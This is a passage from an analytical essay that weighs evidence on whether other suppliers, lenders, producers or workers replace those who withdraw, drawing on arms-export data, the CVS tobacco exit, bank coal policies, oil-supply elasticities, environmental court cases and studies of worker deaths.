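The substitution claim depends on another supplier wanting the business, and there is good evidence that one would. *Business as Usual* (Perlo-Freeman, 2021), a report on the eleven largest arms exporters from the World Peace Foundation at Tufts University, found no clear case in which a major exporter halted its sales when a war broke out. A customer's involvement in conflict was associated with a higher probability of sales from Russia, France, Israel, Spain and the Netherlands. It made no significant difference for the other exporters.

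The United States, Britain and France were the main suppliers to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, even though EU rules forbid exports that would prolong an armed conflict and American law requires officials to consider the risk of escalation.

This can be true even if Erickson is right that governments obey embargoes. They may comply partly because they avoid imposing expensive ones. Perlo-Freeman found that American and European governments tended to withhold arms in "low stakes" cases, where the customer was small or poor and would have bought little anyway. If governments do choose targets this way, the average effect of past embargoes is a poor guide to what would happen if a large exporter refused a rich customer such as Saudi Arabia, because rivals would have far more to gain by stepping in.

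Perlo-Freeman also found that an established supply relationship was one of the strongest predictors of whether one country would sell arms to another in future, which counts against easy substitution. Lasting political friendships could explain this pattern, but so could the cost of changing supplier.

### What it costs to change supplier

The United States supplied 77% of Saudi Arabia's imports of major weapons in 2021–25, according to the latest SIPRI figures (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*). Spain was second with 9.5% and France third with 4.6%, so Russia and China, the substitutes Trump named, can each have supplied no more than France did. Either country would have had to replace most of a modern military's equipment from a very small base.

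The price of the new weapons is only part of the cost of switching suppliers. *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes several other costs. A new type of aircraft needs its own spare parts, mechanics, training and supply chain. It may not be able to share data with the buyer's existing radars and missiles, and connecting them can be very expensive or impossible. A buyer that relied on American grants or loans has to find the money elsewhere. It also has to keep its older American equipment working for years, which is difficult if buying from a rival ends the relationship with the original supplier.

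Switching suppliers is much harder for some weapons than for others. Many countries make rifles, and rifles are much alike. Very few countries make advanced fighter jets, and pilots and mechanics trained on one type need retraining for another. A high offset for ammunition is therefore weak evidence that the offset for aircraft would be high.

The scope of the refusal also matters. The Stimson Center argues that a complete embargo may leave a buyer no choice but to look elsewhere, whereas a narrow suspension or a condition on use may not be enough reason to switch suppliers. An exporter that withholds one type of bomb might therefore be less likely to be replaced than one that withholds everything. Although one type of bomb is easier to replace than an arsenal, a buyer that goes to a rival for it risks losing the rest of its supplies from the original exporter.

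The difficulty of switching suppliers also holds back buyers who want to leave. The Dutch government wants to depend less on arms suppliers outside Europe, but its minister for arms procurement told parliament in November 2026 that Israeli weapons and components would stay in the Dutch arsenal for now, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Defence to keep buying Israeli weapons when European alternatives fall short* (2026).

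### Pakistan and the limits of Chinese replacement

The United States has armed Pakistan on and off since the early Cold War. It cut or suspended its assistance several times, notably over Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and after military coups. The Soviet Union was the obvious alternative, as the only other country with equally sophisticated weapons. But Pakistan bought almost nothing from it, even during American suspensions, because changing sides in the Cold War was too difficult.

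China's sales to Pakistan rose noticeably when American supplies stopped, but they offset the loss of rifles much more than the loss of air power. For most of the Cold War, the Stimson Center notes, China sent mainly small arms and other less advanced equipment. It did not offer an equivalent of the F-16, the American fighter that Pakistan first obtained in the 1980s. Pakistan valued these aircraft enough to make limited concessions to Washington to keep them supplied and maintained. A list of contracts would therefore overstate how far China filled the gap.

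China has since become a much better substitute. It now exports modern weapons and produces the JF-17 fighter jointly with Pakistan. George and colleagues put China's share of Pakistan's arms imports at 80% in 2021–25, up from 73% in the previous five years, while Pakistan's total arms imports rose by 66%. If the United States refused to sell to Pakistan today, the offset would probably be far higher than during the Cold War.

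American refusals probably contributed to this, because Pakistan learned from them not to rely on Washington. But Pakistan and China are also both rivals of India, and the United States was building closer military ties with India over the same period. Some of the growth in Chinese sales would have happened even if the United States had never suspended anything.

### Turkey, which stayed with NATO equipment

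Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978, after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus. Turkey belonged to NATO and had built its forces around American equipment. The Stimson Center describes the result as a severe shortage of military supplies, so other suppliers clearly replaced well under 100% of the withheld American supplies in those three years.

The embargo also persuaded Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and Turkey kept investing after American supplies resumed. Over the following decades, the share of its equipment that came from abroad fell from 70% to 30%. It is uncertain how much of this fall to attribute to the three-year embargo, because a growing economy with ambitious governments might have built up an arms industry anyway. Still, an analyst who stopped counting in 1978 would have concluded that the United States was hard to replace, and would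 have missed that Turkey had itself replaced much of its foreign supply by 2020.

A later dispute tested whether Turkey would replace American aircraft with Russian ones. Turkey bought the Russian S-400 air defence system over American objections, and the United States expelled it from the programme that builds the F-35, an advanced American-led fighter. Turkey threatened to order Russian Su-35 fighters, which many observers took for a bargaining tactic. When the Stimson Center's study appeared in 2023, Turkey was still pressing the United States for more F-16s. It had also refrained from activating the S-400, for fear of losing access to Western aircraft.

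The reasons were largely practical. No country outside the United States operates more F-16s than Turkey, which also has factories and workshops that make and maintain them. Switching even to a European fighter would have required a costly reorganisation, and switching to a Russian one would also have damaged Turkey's position in NATO.

Turkey found replacements, mostly within NATO. In 2021–25 its three largest suppliers were Germany, Spain and Italy, which together provided 79% of its imports, and its total imports were about 10% lower than in the previous five years. These suppliers were America's allies, and allies can agree to refuse together. Several EU countries suspended sales in 2019, after Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in northern Syria. If an American official had said that someone else would arm Turkey, that "someone else" would largely have been governments that Washington could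 try to persuade.

### Armed drones

Armed drones fit the substitution claim better. For years the United States refused to sell its armed Predator and Reaper drones to most countries, including friendly Arab states such as Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. One reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to restrict sales of missiles and large drones. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as to Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

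Switching suppliers was easy because few of these buyers had a fleet of armed drones to abandon. A drone also comes with its own control station and needs less from the rest of an air force than a new fighter does. But the replacements were not always as good. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after acquiring them.

Turkey also failed to obtain armed drones from the United States. It developed its own, and its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, has sold to dozens of countries. Turkey's exports of major weapons of all kinds grew by 122% between 2016–20 and 2021–25. Turkey had wanted an independent arms industry since the 1970s and might have built drones regardless of the American refusal. But if the refusal was a major cause, it created a new exporter that supplied many customers the United States had never considered, and the worldwide offset could be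 above 100%.

### The collapse in Russian exports

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has needed much of its military production for itself. Its arms exports in 2021–25 were 64% lower than in 2016–20, and its share of the world total fell from 21% to 6.8%. For its customers, the effect was similar to a large supplier leaving the market, though Russia did not refuse them on principle. If other exporters readily replace lost supply, these customers' total arms imports should have stayed about the same.

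World arms exports rose by 9.2% from their 2016–20 level, even though Russia's fell sharply. The extra weapons went to Europe, where imports more than trebled as Ukraine fought the invasion and NATO members rearmed. Deliveries to the rest of the world fell by about a sixth. The world total therefore overstates how far other suppliers replaced Russia. If world trade in 2016–20 is set at 100, Russian exports fell by about 13 or 14 points and everyone else's rose by about 23, an apparent offset of roughly 170%.

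The figures for individual customers are more useful. George and colleagues attribute the fall in Russian exports largely to Algeria, China and Egypt. Their fact sheet does not give Russia's earlier share of those countries' imports, but the totals set an upper limit on the offset. If Algeria's arms imports in 2016–20 are set at 100, its imports in 2021–25 were 22, of which Russia supplied 39%, or about 9. Had Russia supplied all of the earlier imports, its sales would have fallen by 91 and other suppliers would have added 13, an offset of 15%. If Russia's earlier share was lower, the offset was lower too.

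| Customer | Change in total imports | Russia's share, 2021–25 | Offset by other foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | −78% | 39% | At most 15% |
| China | −72% | 66% | At most 12% |
| Egypt | −51% | Not among the top three | At most 49% |
| India | −4% | 40% | About 68% |

For India, the fact sheet does give Russia's earlier share of arms imports, 51%, so the table has an estimate instead of an upper limit. For every 100 units of arms India imported in 2016–20, its imports from Russia fell by about 13 units, and its imports from other countries, notably France and Israel, grew by about 9.

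Vietnam, another long-standing customer of Russia, was not among the 40 largest arms importers in 2021–25, so its share of world imports was at most about 0.5%. Imports across South East Asia fell by 30%.

Most of these customers appear not to have replaced what they had bought from Russia, but I would be cautious about reading this as proof that nobody stepped in. Algeria is often secretive about its purchases, and SIPRI warns that its estimate of the country's imports may be too low. Those imports had also peaked in 2016–20, and a country that has just bought a new fleet does not need another one straight away. China bought less abroad because it was making more of its own weapons, which is a form of substitution that import figures do not capture.

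India had been moving away from Russia for a decade, and Russia's share of its arms imports had already fallen from 70% in 2011–15 to 51% in 2016–20. To the extent that Russia lost orders because India had already chosen French aircraft, the replacement caused the withdrawal, and the 68% does not measure how other suppliers responded to it.

Countries that lost no supplier offer a rough comparison. South Korea's imports fell by 54% and Australia's by 39%, though both bought overwhelmingly from the United States in 2021–25. Arms purchases come in large, irregular orders, so imports can fall this much without any embargo or shortage. Egypt's 51% fall is between those two, but Algeria's 78% fall is much larger than either. Imports by Morocco, Algeria's neighbour and rival, rose by 12%.

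The periods are also a problem, because the later one includes 2021, before the invasion, and deliveries come years after contracts. SIPRI's next few reports will therefore be a better test of whether the replacements were late or never came.

### The F-35 parts cases

Lawsuits over parts for Israel's F-35s have raised the question of whether a supplier that withdraws is replaced, as have cases about coal and oil. Companies in several countries make components for the aircraft and deliver them into a shared international supply. In February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague banned the delivery of such parts from the Netherlands to Israel. The court saw a risk that they would contribute to serious violations of humanitarian law, according to *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop. Because that test concerns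 how the exported parts might be used, judges can apply it without working out whether Israel would end up with fewer parts.

Within about a month, the broadcaster NOS reported from confidential documents that the defence ministry wanted diplomats to look for ways other countries could make the deliveries instead. Had the plan worked, the offset might have been close to 100%, but only because the country that withdrew had arranged its own replacement. Figures on Israel's supplies would look the same as if another exporter had stepped in unprompted. The plan to search for alternatives suggests that officials did not expect replacement to be automatic.

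The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the government, not the judges, should assess the risk. It gave ministers six weeks to reconsider the export licence and kept the ban in force in the meantime.

British ministers suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024 but exempted F-35 parts that went into the international fleet's shared supply. They argued that they could not keep these parts from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet, including the aircraft of NATO allies. In June 2025 the High Court in London dismissed a challenge to the exemption by the Palestinian organisation Al-Haq, ruling that the decision belonged to ministers answerable to Parliament.

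The British argument implies a low offset, at least in the short run. If factories elsewhere could quickly have made the same parts, a British withdrawal would not have disrupted anyone's fleet. A government cannot consistently defend its exports by saying that its parts are indispensable and also say that another manufacturer would supply them just as soon.

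## Companies that stopped selling, lending or drilling

Arms deals are few, large and often secret, so it is hard to tell what a refusal changed. Ordinary companies leave better records. When a pharmacy chain stops selling cigarettes or a bank stops lending to coal companies, researchers can follow thousands of purchases or loans and compare them with those of similar customers whose store or bank did not withdraw.

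### Cigarettes at CVS

On 3 September 2014 CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco at its more than 7,800 stores. Fortune (2015) reported that it gave up some $2 billion of sales a year. Its customers could buy the same packs at a petrol station or another pharmacy, so fully replacing CVS should have been easy, and certainly easier than it was for prisons to replace drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions.

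Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, looked first at 8,952 households that scanned all their purchases for a market research firm and had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco. They counted a household as having stopped if it later went six months without buying any cigarettes. Of the 185 households that had bought only at CVS, 31% stopped, compared with 19% of those that had bought only elsewhere. After adjusting for income, past purchases and other differences, the CVS households were 38% more likely to stop, with a margin of error from 6% to 81%.

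The adjustment matters because people who bought only at CVS were lighter smokers, who may find it easier to quit. A comparison with the previous year helps to rule out that explanation. In the six months after the withdrawal, 27% of CVS-only households stopped, up from 17% in the same months a year earlier, while 12% of other households stopped in both years. The two CVS-only groups were small, though, at 94 and 121 households.

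Another 453 households, less loyal to CVS, had bought cigarettes both there and elsewhere. They accounted for about three-quarters of the packs that the panel bought at CVS, and they were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than people who had never bought them there.

Polinski and colleagues measured total cigarette sales using shop records from 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market and three states where it had no stores. Sales in the 13 states drifted down relative to the comparison states, with no sudden drop in September. Over eight months, smokers in the 13 states bought about 95 million fewer packs than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from 39 million to 152 million. The researchers put the reduction at 1% of sales.

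The study does not report an offset, but its household data allow a rough estimate. CVS had sold about 3.4% of the cigarettes that the panel bought. If its share was the same in the 13 states and total sales there fell by 1%, other shops replaced about 70% of CVS's cigarette sales. CVS's share was probably higher in those states, which would raise the offset.

This figure is uncertain for two reasons. Polinski and colleagues also describe the reduction as about five packs per smoker. If five packs were 1% of purchases, the average smoker would have been buying two packs a day, which is too many. At one pack a day, five packs would be 2% of purchases and the offset would be about 40%. The household results, however, suggest a higher offset. The extra households that stopped buying cigarettes had bought only about 2% of CVS's cigarettes, so nearly all of a 1% fall in total sales would have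 to come from people who cut down without stopping, or from some other cause, such as the prominent anti-smoking campaign that CVS launched at the same time.

CVS also paid for the study and employed all of its authors. The evidence that some customers gave up cigarettes is fairly good, but the offset could range from about 40% to nearly 100%.

### Banks that stopped lending to coal

A coal company that loses its bank has more trouble finding another than a smoker whose local shop stops selling cigarettes. A new lender has to learn about the company's business before risking hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine or power station, and it may charge a higher interest rate because of the uncertainty.

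Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, identified 82 banks that published restrictions on coal finance between 2014 and 2021. They scored each policy's strictness as the share of deals on a standard list that it banned. Japan's MUFG scored 0.14 and Britain's Barclays 0.93. They then followed the loans and bonds of 486 companies that together mine about three-quarters of the world's coal.

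A bank might drop coal because its coal clients were already shrinking, which would make the withdrawal's effect look larger than it was. Green and Vallee therefore measured each company's exposure to the banks' coal policies using the banks it had borrowed from in 2009–13, before any of the policies existed, and compared companies of similar size in the same country. A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between companies) issued 20% less debt a year.

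They found no statistically detectable sign that these companies borrowed more from banks without a coal policy or raised money by selling shares. They may have missed some substitution, because several banks usually share a large loan and the data on how much each one lends are poor. A company's remaining banks could have lent more. But the exposed companies' total long-term debt also fell, which would be odd if they had replaced the money.

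The policies also affected power stations. After 2015, a coal plant whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure to the policies was 41% more likely to close in a given year than a plant whose owner had none. Before 2015, when the policies did not yet bind, exposure made no difference. Green and Vallee initially estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions by 2021, but lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons in the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*.

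These figures do not give an offset for coal as a whole. The study compares companies that lost their banks with companies that kept them, and some that kept them may have gained business from those that didn't. If one plant closes and a competitor that kept its banks burns more coal to supply the same customers, the gap between them widens by more than total coal use falls. The draft's estimate of one gigaton also leaves out emissions from whatever replaced the closed plants' electricity. Green and Vallee call it an upper bound for that reason and suggest halving it.

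The result also depended on how many banks took part. The banks that adopted policies had been providing 60% of the coal industry's debt, so a company that relied on them had far fewer other lenders to turn to. Green and Vallee contrast this with Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice campaign that affected a small set of banks. Another study found that when those banks dropped borrowers, the borrowers fully replaced the lost credit.

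*Can Banks Save Mountains?* examines banks' earlier policies against mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away a summit to reach the coal, and finds no meaningful change in average lending or mining. Green and Vallee think this is because the banks did not follow their own policies. If they are right, the case is weak evidence for or against substitution, because the banks withdrew hardly any lending for others to replace.

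### Polluting plants that changed hands

A company under pressure over a polluting factory can clean it up, close it or sell it. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) found that American companies mostly sell. When the paper's index of environmental pressure on a company rose by one standard deviation, the company became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9–31% more likely to close one or reduce its pollution.

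One study matched 888 plant sales between 2000 and 2020 to the toxic releases that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. It used difference-in-differences to compare the change in pollution at plants that were sold with the change at plants that kept their owner, and found no detectable difference.

Duchin and colleagues also added up the pollution from all the plants of both companies, and that total did not fall either. They checked the total because pollution could have fallen at plants that weren't sold. A seller might have kept the plants it could clean and spent the proceeds on cleaning them, or a buyer might have run its other plants less.

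The buyers tended to face less pressure. They were more often privately held and less often rated on their environmental and social conduct. Many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. The sellers' environmental ratings improved sharply, and regulators took action against them less often.

The offset for pollution was therefore close to 100%. The study measured toxic chemicals at American plants, not carbon emissions, but the reason for the result is general enough to apply to a coal mine or an oil field.

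### What other oil producers make up

Oil production is the best-studied case of withdrawal. Prest and colleagues collected nine estimates of how world oil supply responds to price and 21 of how demand does. The supply elasticities average 0.42 and the demand elasticities 0.33, so by the offset formula, other producers would replace 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%, of the oil withdrawn.

Norway pumps about 2% of the world's oil, according to Science Norway, a research news site. If it halved its output, the cut would be about 930,000 barrels a day, based on 2019 world production of about 93.4 million. The price would rise by 1.3%, other producers would add about 520,000 barrels a day, and the world would use about 410,000 fewer. The table shows the same calculation with the most extreme estimates that Prest and colleagues kept.

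| Estimates used | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Offset | Fall in world oil use (barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.42 | 0.33 | 56% | 410,000 |
| Lowest supply, highest demand | 0.25 | 0.53 | 32% | 630,000 |
| Highest supply, lowest demand | 0.55 | 0.12 | 82% | 170,000 |

The oil that replaces Norwegian oil would be slightly dirtier on average, as supporters of Norwegian oil often point out. Prest and colleagues estimate that a European barrel emits 480 kilograms from the well to the exhaust pipe, compared with a world average of 520. If other producers replaced 56% of the withdrawn oil, they would restore 61% of the emissions, and the cut would still avoid 39%. The replacement oil would have to emit about 860 kilograms a barrel to cancel the benefit, and even oil from Canada's oil sands averages only 650.

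Wood Mackenzie's *The Norwegian emissions dilemma* reaches the opposite conclusion. The consultancy compared continued development in Norway with a scenario in which Norway approves no new fields and Europe replaces the lost oil and gas with imports. Emissions from producing and transporting the fuel were 230 million tonnes higher between 2024 and 2040 in the second scenario. But that scenario assumes imports will replace the lost production, so the result isn't evidence that they would. The comparison also holds consumption fixed, so it leaves out any emissions avoided by using less fuel. About three-quarters of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from its final use, mostly burning.

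In *Climate policies in a fossil fuel producing country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues asked how Norway could most cheaply reduce world emissions through action at home, allowing for responses in foreign markets. They found that most of the reduction should come from extracting less oil. If other producers had replaced nearly all of that oil, cutting extraction would have barely reduced emissions, at great expense.

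Gas may behave differently. Offshore Norge (2021), the industry's association, pointed out that if Russian pipeline gas replaced Norwegian gas at a cost below the European price, the price would not rise, Europeans would not use less, and the offset would be 100%. This was a reasonable concern in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its pipeline deliveries to Europe collapsed, and so did the spare capacity the argument relied on. Offshore Norge also mentioned shipped gas and coal as possible replacements. Shipped gas costs more to deliver, and coal is much dirtier.

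Ahlvik and colleagues simulate a tax adopted by Norway and the rest of the OECD. By 2050, OECD members would produce about 5 billion fewer barrels a year and other countries would produce 2.1–3.5 billion more, offsetting 41–70% of the reduction. The tax would still cut emissions by about two-thirds as much as a worldwide tax.

Ahlvik and colleagues add that oil companies elsewhere will explore for new fields only if they expect the higher price to last, so a withdrawal that everyone believes is permanent may be offset more than one that looks temporary. The past tax reforms behind their estimates may have seemed reversible, in which case the model understates how much of the lost production other companies would replace.

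### Why selling and closing have different offsets

When a company sells a working oil field, the wells, workers and customers usually go with it. The buyer faces the same costs and oil price as the seller did, so it has the same reason to keep pumping. The sale doesn't make oil scarcer or reduce how much people use.

If the company closes the field instead, the replacement has to come from other fields. Those fields produce more only at a higher price, which leads some customers to use less. The table shows the difference for a field that produces 100,000 barrels a day, using the 56% offset for oil.

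| What the owner does | Output that replaces the owner's | Fall in world oil use |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to a company that keeps pumping | 100,000, from the same field | 0 |
| Closes the field early | 56,000, from other fields | 44,000 |
| Sells to a buyer who closes it early | 56,000, from other fields | 44,000 |
| Closes it when it had run dry anyway | None needed | 0 |

Prest and colleagues describe proposals for investors to buy oil wells and coal-fired power stations, retire them, and earn carbon credits for the emissions avoided.

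Selling a plant can change its output. A buyer that pays more to borrow may invest less and let the plant run down, which lowers the offset. But a buyer under less scrutiny may keep the plant open longer than the seller would have, which raises the offset above 100%. Duchin and colleagues found that sold and kept plants survived at similar rates, so neither effect seems to have been large in their sample.

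Buyers paid less for the plants that polluted most. If companies come to expect a low price when they sell, they have less reason to build such plants, a slower effect that a study of existing plants would miss. The price would have to fall a long way to deter much building, and Duchin and colleagues do not test whether it has fallen that far.

Whether a company's "exit" from coal or oil reduces global emissions therefore depends on what happened to the mine or the wells. Selling them removes all their emissions from the company's own total but leaves global emissions roughly unchanged.

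### Coal and oil in court

Many countries require officials to assess a project's environmental effects before approving it, so judges have had to rule on the substitution claim. If other mines would supply the same coal anyway, a new mine adds nothing to the world's emissions, and officials can record its effect on the climate as zero.

The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases to extend two mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The bureau reasoned that power companies would get the coal elsewhere if it refused, so national emissions would be the same. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court in Denver held that this assumption was irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

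Refusing the leases would eventually have left a gap of about 230 million tons of coal a year. The court wanted evidence of whether other mines could fill it, how fast they could dig and what their coal would cost, and the bureau had not provided it. Powder River coal is unusually cheap, and if its replacement cost more, some power companies would switch to gas or other fuels. The bureau did not have to use any particular economic model, but it could not assert an offset of 100% without evidence. The court ordered a new analysis and left the leases in force in the meantime.

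In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine near Gloucester, New South Wales. It argued that if the mine were refused, steelmakers would buy their coal from new mines in other countries. Brian Preston, chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected this argument because the company had not proved that any such mine would open in place of its own. He also held that officials can't rationally approve a harmful project on the theory that the harm will happen anyway, a view about responsibility that would apply even if the substitution claim were true. The mine's effects on the landscape and the town were reason enough to refuse it, so the outcome did not depend on whether another mine would replace it.

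Other judges have accepted the claim. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal upheld a lower court's ruling on the proposed Alpha mine. The lower court had found that power stations would burn as much coal from other sources without the mine.

A later American case concerned a more sophisticated version of the argument. The federal agency for offshore energy used an economic model to assess Liberty, an oil project off Alaska, and concluded that emissions would be slightly higher without it because the replacement oil would be dirtier. The model left out how foreign consumers would respond to a change in the oil price, which amounted to assuming that they would use the same amount of oil at any price. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), another federal appeals court overturned the project's approval and held that the agency had to estimate the foreign response or explain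 properly why it could not.

The US Supreme Court has since made such challenges harder. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, that judges must defer substantially to its choices about what to analyse and how, and that a flaw in the analysis does not by itself invalidate an approval.

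The Supreme Court did not consider whether other producers would replace the oil, and it did not overrule the Wyoming decision. An agency could still lose if it claims an offset of exactly 100% without evidence, because its analysis must be reasonable and reasonably explained. But it is now much safer from challenge if it uses doubtful elasticities to model an offset of 90%. It may also be able to avoid the question of substitution by treating the power stations that burn the coal as separate projects. American courts will then have fewer chances to ask for the evidence that the Denver court wanted. The ruling has no force in Australia, where a mining company that relies on substitution may still have to show which other mine would produce the coal.

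## Workers who leave or turn down a job

Workers often quit firms that are already in trouble, so comparing firms that people left with firms where they stayed doesn't reliably show the effect of a departure. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths, such as those from strokes or accidents. These seldom have anything to do with the firm's prospects, so the firm's response shows how far it can replace the worker.

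### Sudden deaths in small German firms

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used social security records to study 33,983 deaths at German firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. They left out people aged 65 or over and anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, since the employer might have expected those deaths. They matched each worker who died with one who did not, choosing someone of the same age, sex and level of education and with similar pay, at a firm of the same size with similar average pay. They matched on data from four years before the death so that they could compare the firms in the years just before it, and found that the two groups had developed alike.

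A year after the death, the firm had lost 0.87 of a worker on average. The figure is below one because some of the people who died would have left by then anyway, judging by the comparison group. But total staff was only 0.34 workers lower, so the firm had made up 0.53 of the 0.87, an offset of 61%.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the firm's staff | 0.34 | 0.12 | Near zero |
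| Extra workers hired from outside | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

By the second year the offset was close to or above 80%. If the later gaps were really zero, the firm lost about half a year of one person's work in total. Almost nine in ten of the extra hires were in the same broad occupation as the worker who died. Colleagues also became slightly more likely to stay, which helped keep up the headcount without hiring.

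Refilling the post was expensive, though. The firms raised the remaining workers' pay by about 0.7% in the first year. Over five years they paid each colleague an extra €534 and got an extra 0.022 years of work from each, or about €24,300 per extra year of work, roughly one annual salary. A firm would hardly pay that if it could cheaply hire an equally good newcomer. Using a fuller model, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs 65–278% of annual pay. The low figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. In surveys, employers usually put the cost at about one month's pay, but they may count only the obvious costs, such as training, and leave out the time a newcomer takes to become as useful as the person who left. Jäger and colleagues' estimate is about twice as high where few people in the area do the same work, although the pay differences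 behind that comparison were not statistically significant.

These results don't show what happened to output, because the data contain no revenue or productivity figures. A firm that replaced an excellent mechanic with a mediocre one would count as fully recovered. Jäger and colleagues cite an American study of worker deaths by Isen (2013), which found that revenue fell by more than the firms saved in wages. There is also a hint of lost output in the German data. When a manager died, the pay of the remaining workers tended to fall instead of rising, especially in other occupations, as one would expect if their work had become less valuable without the manager. The estimate is imprecise because few managers died.

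The 61% is also an offset for one firm, and the offset for its industry may be much lower. The study does not report where the replacements came from, but suppose that half came from rivals in the same industry. If the rivals then refilled 61% of the resulting vacancies, again hiring half of the new workers from each other, and so on, workers from outside the industry would replace only about 44% of the original loss.

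A resignation should leave a shorter gap than a death, because someone who resigns usually gives notice and can train a successor. Replacing someone who turns down an offer should be easier still, since the employer has a list of other candidates and has lost no experience. But a worker who resigns may take customers or knowledge to a competitor. For ordinary jobs at ordinary firms, I expect employers to make up most of the lost headcount within a year or two.

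### Inventors, founders and chief executives

People who have built up a working relationship with their colleagues are harder to replace. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared these inventors' co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4% less, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The gap widened gradually, so a few months lost on an interrupted project can't fully explain it.

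Most of the loss came from inventions that the two would have made together. In the years after the death, the survivors' patents fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% not counting those shared with the person who died. The loss was greater when the two had worked together closely. The researchers found no significant loss when the person who died had been earning much less than the survivor.

Other inventors at the same company who had never patented with the person who died lost nothing and even patented slightly more, perhaps because they got that person's promotion or budget. The company may therefore have made up part of the team's loss, but the study does not add up the company's patents to show how much. A death probably also does more harm to a team than a resignation would, since an inventor who changes employer can sometimes keep working with the same partners. Many of the teams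 in the study already spanned more than one company.

Founders of young firms are even harder to replace. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, compared 205 Norwegian firms whose majority owner died with similar firms whose owner lived. The death lowered a firm's chance of surviving by about 25% and doubled its risk of bankruptcy. Becker and Hvide had expected the firms to recover after the initial upheaval, but saw no sign of recovery even four or five years later. Sales fell further than employment, so a count of staff would have understated the damage. The effect was weaker for firms more than seven years old. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied nearly 1,500 deaths and estimated that the larger startups lost about 60% of their sales on average.

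Early employees can matter for the same reason. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) examined about 25,000 American startups in which a member of the original team died. Losing a non-founder who had joined in the first year reduced employment by 8% and revenue by 12%, and the firms had not recovered ten years later. When the person had joined in the second year, the effect disappeared within two or three years. Choi and colleagues think the first employees hold much of a new firm's know-how and working habits, which the firm can't get by hiring from outside.

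A company's results can suffer when it loses its chief executive, even though it always fills the post. Becker and Hvide cite work by Morten Bennedsen and co-authors, who found that a company's operating return on assets fell by about one percentage point around the death of its chief executive. The return fell by about as much when the chief executive spent more than 30 days of a year in hospital.

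Replacing a leader can also help. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied American startups financed by venture capital. Those that replaced a founder did worse on average, but that may be because investors tend to step in when a startup is already struggling. To isolate the effect of replacement, they used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affected how many outside executives were available. On that evidence, replacing the founder improved performance. This does not contradict the Norwegian result, because investors can choose when to replace a founder and who takes over, which they cannot do when a leader dies.

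These studies measure what a firm or a team loses. If a startup closes and its customers go to a competitor, the industry may sell as much as before. So a founder who shuts down a surveillance software company may not reduce the amount of surveillance, even if nobody else could have run the company as well.

### Higher pay for work that people think immoral

Most of the jobs in these studies were uncontroversial. An employer that makes weapons or cigarettes may have fewer people to choose from and might have to pay more. Adam Smith made this argument in 1776 about opera singers, whose profession was then disreputable. He predicted that if the prejudice faded, more people would apply and the pay would fall.

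In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested the idea in Switzerland. They asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with wages from a national survey, allowing for workers' age, experience, management duties and other differences. Wages were 14.8% higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral. The researchers had chosen those industries themselves, so they repeated the test with a list drawn up by assistants who did not know its purpose. The premium was then 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broader sample of the population. Weapons makers might still pay more for some reason that the survey did not record, such as unusual skills.

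Other evidence supports this. Schneider and colleagues cite *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2020), which found that firms and sectors with better environmental ratings pay less for the same occupation. They also cite an experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in which a firm attracted substantially more applicants by advertising its work as socially oriented. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris both warned in their reports for 2015 that their image made recruitment difficult. CNBC reported in 2019 that Facebook was struggling to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users.

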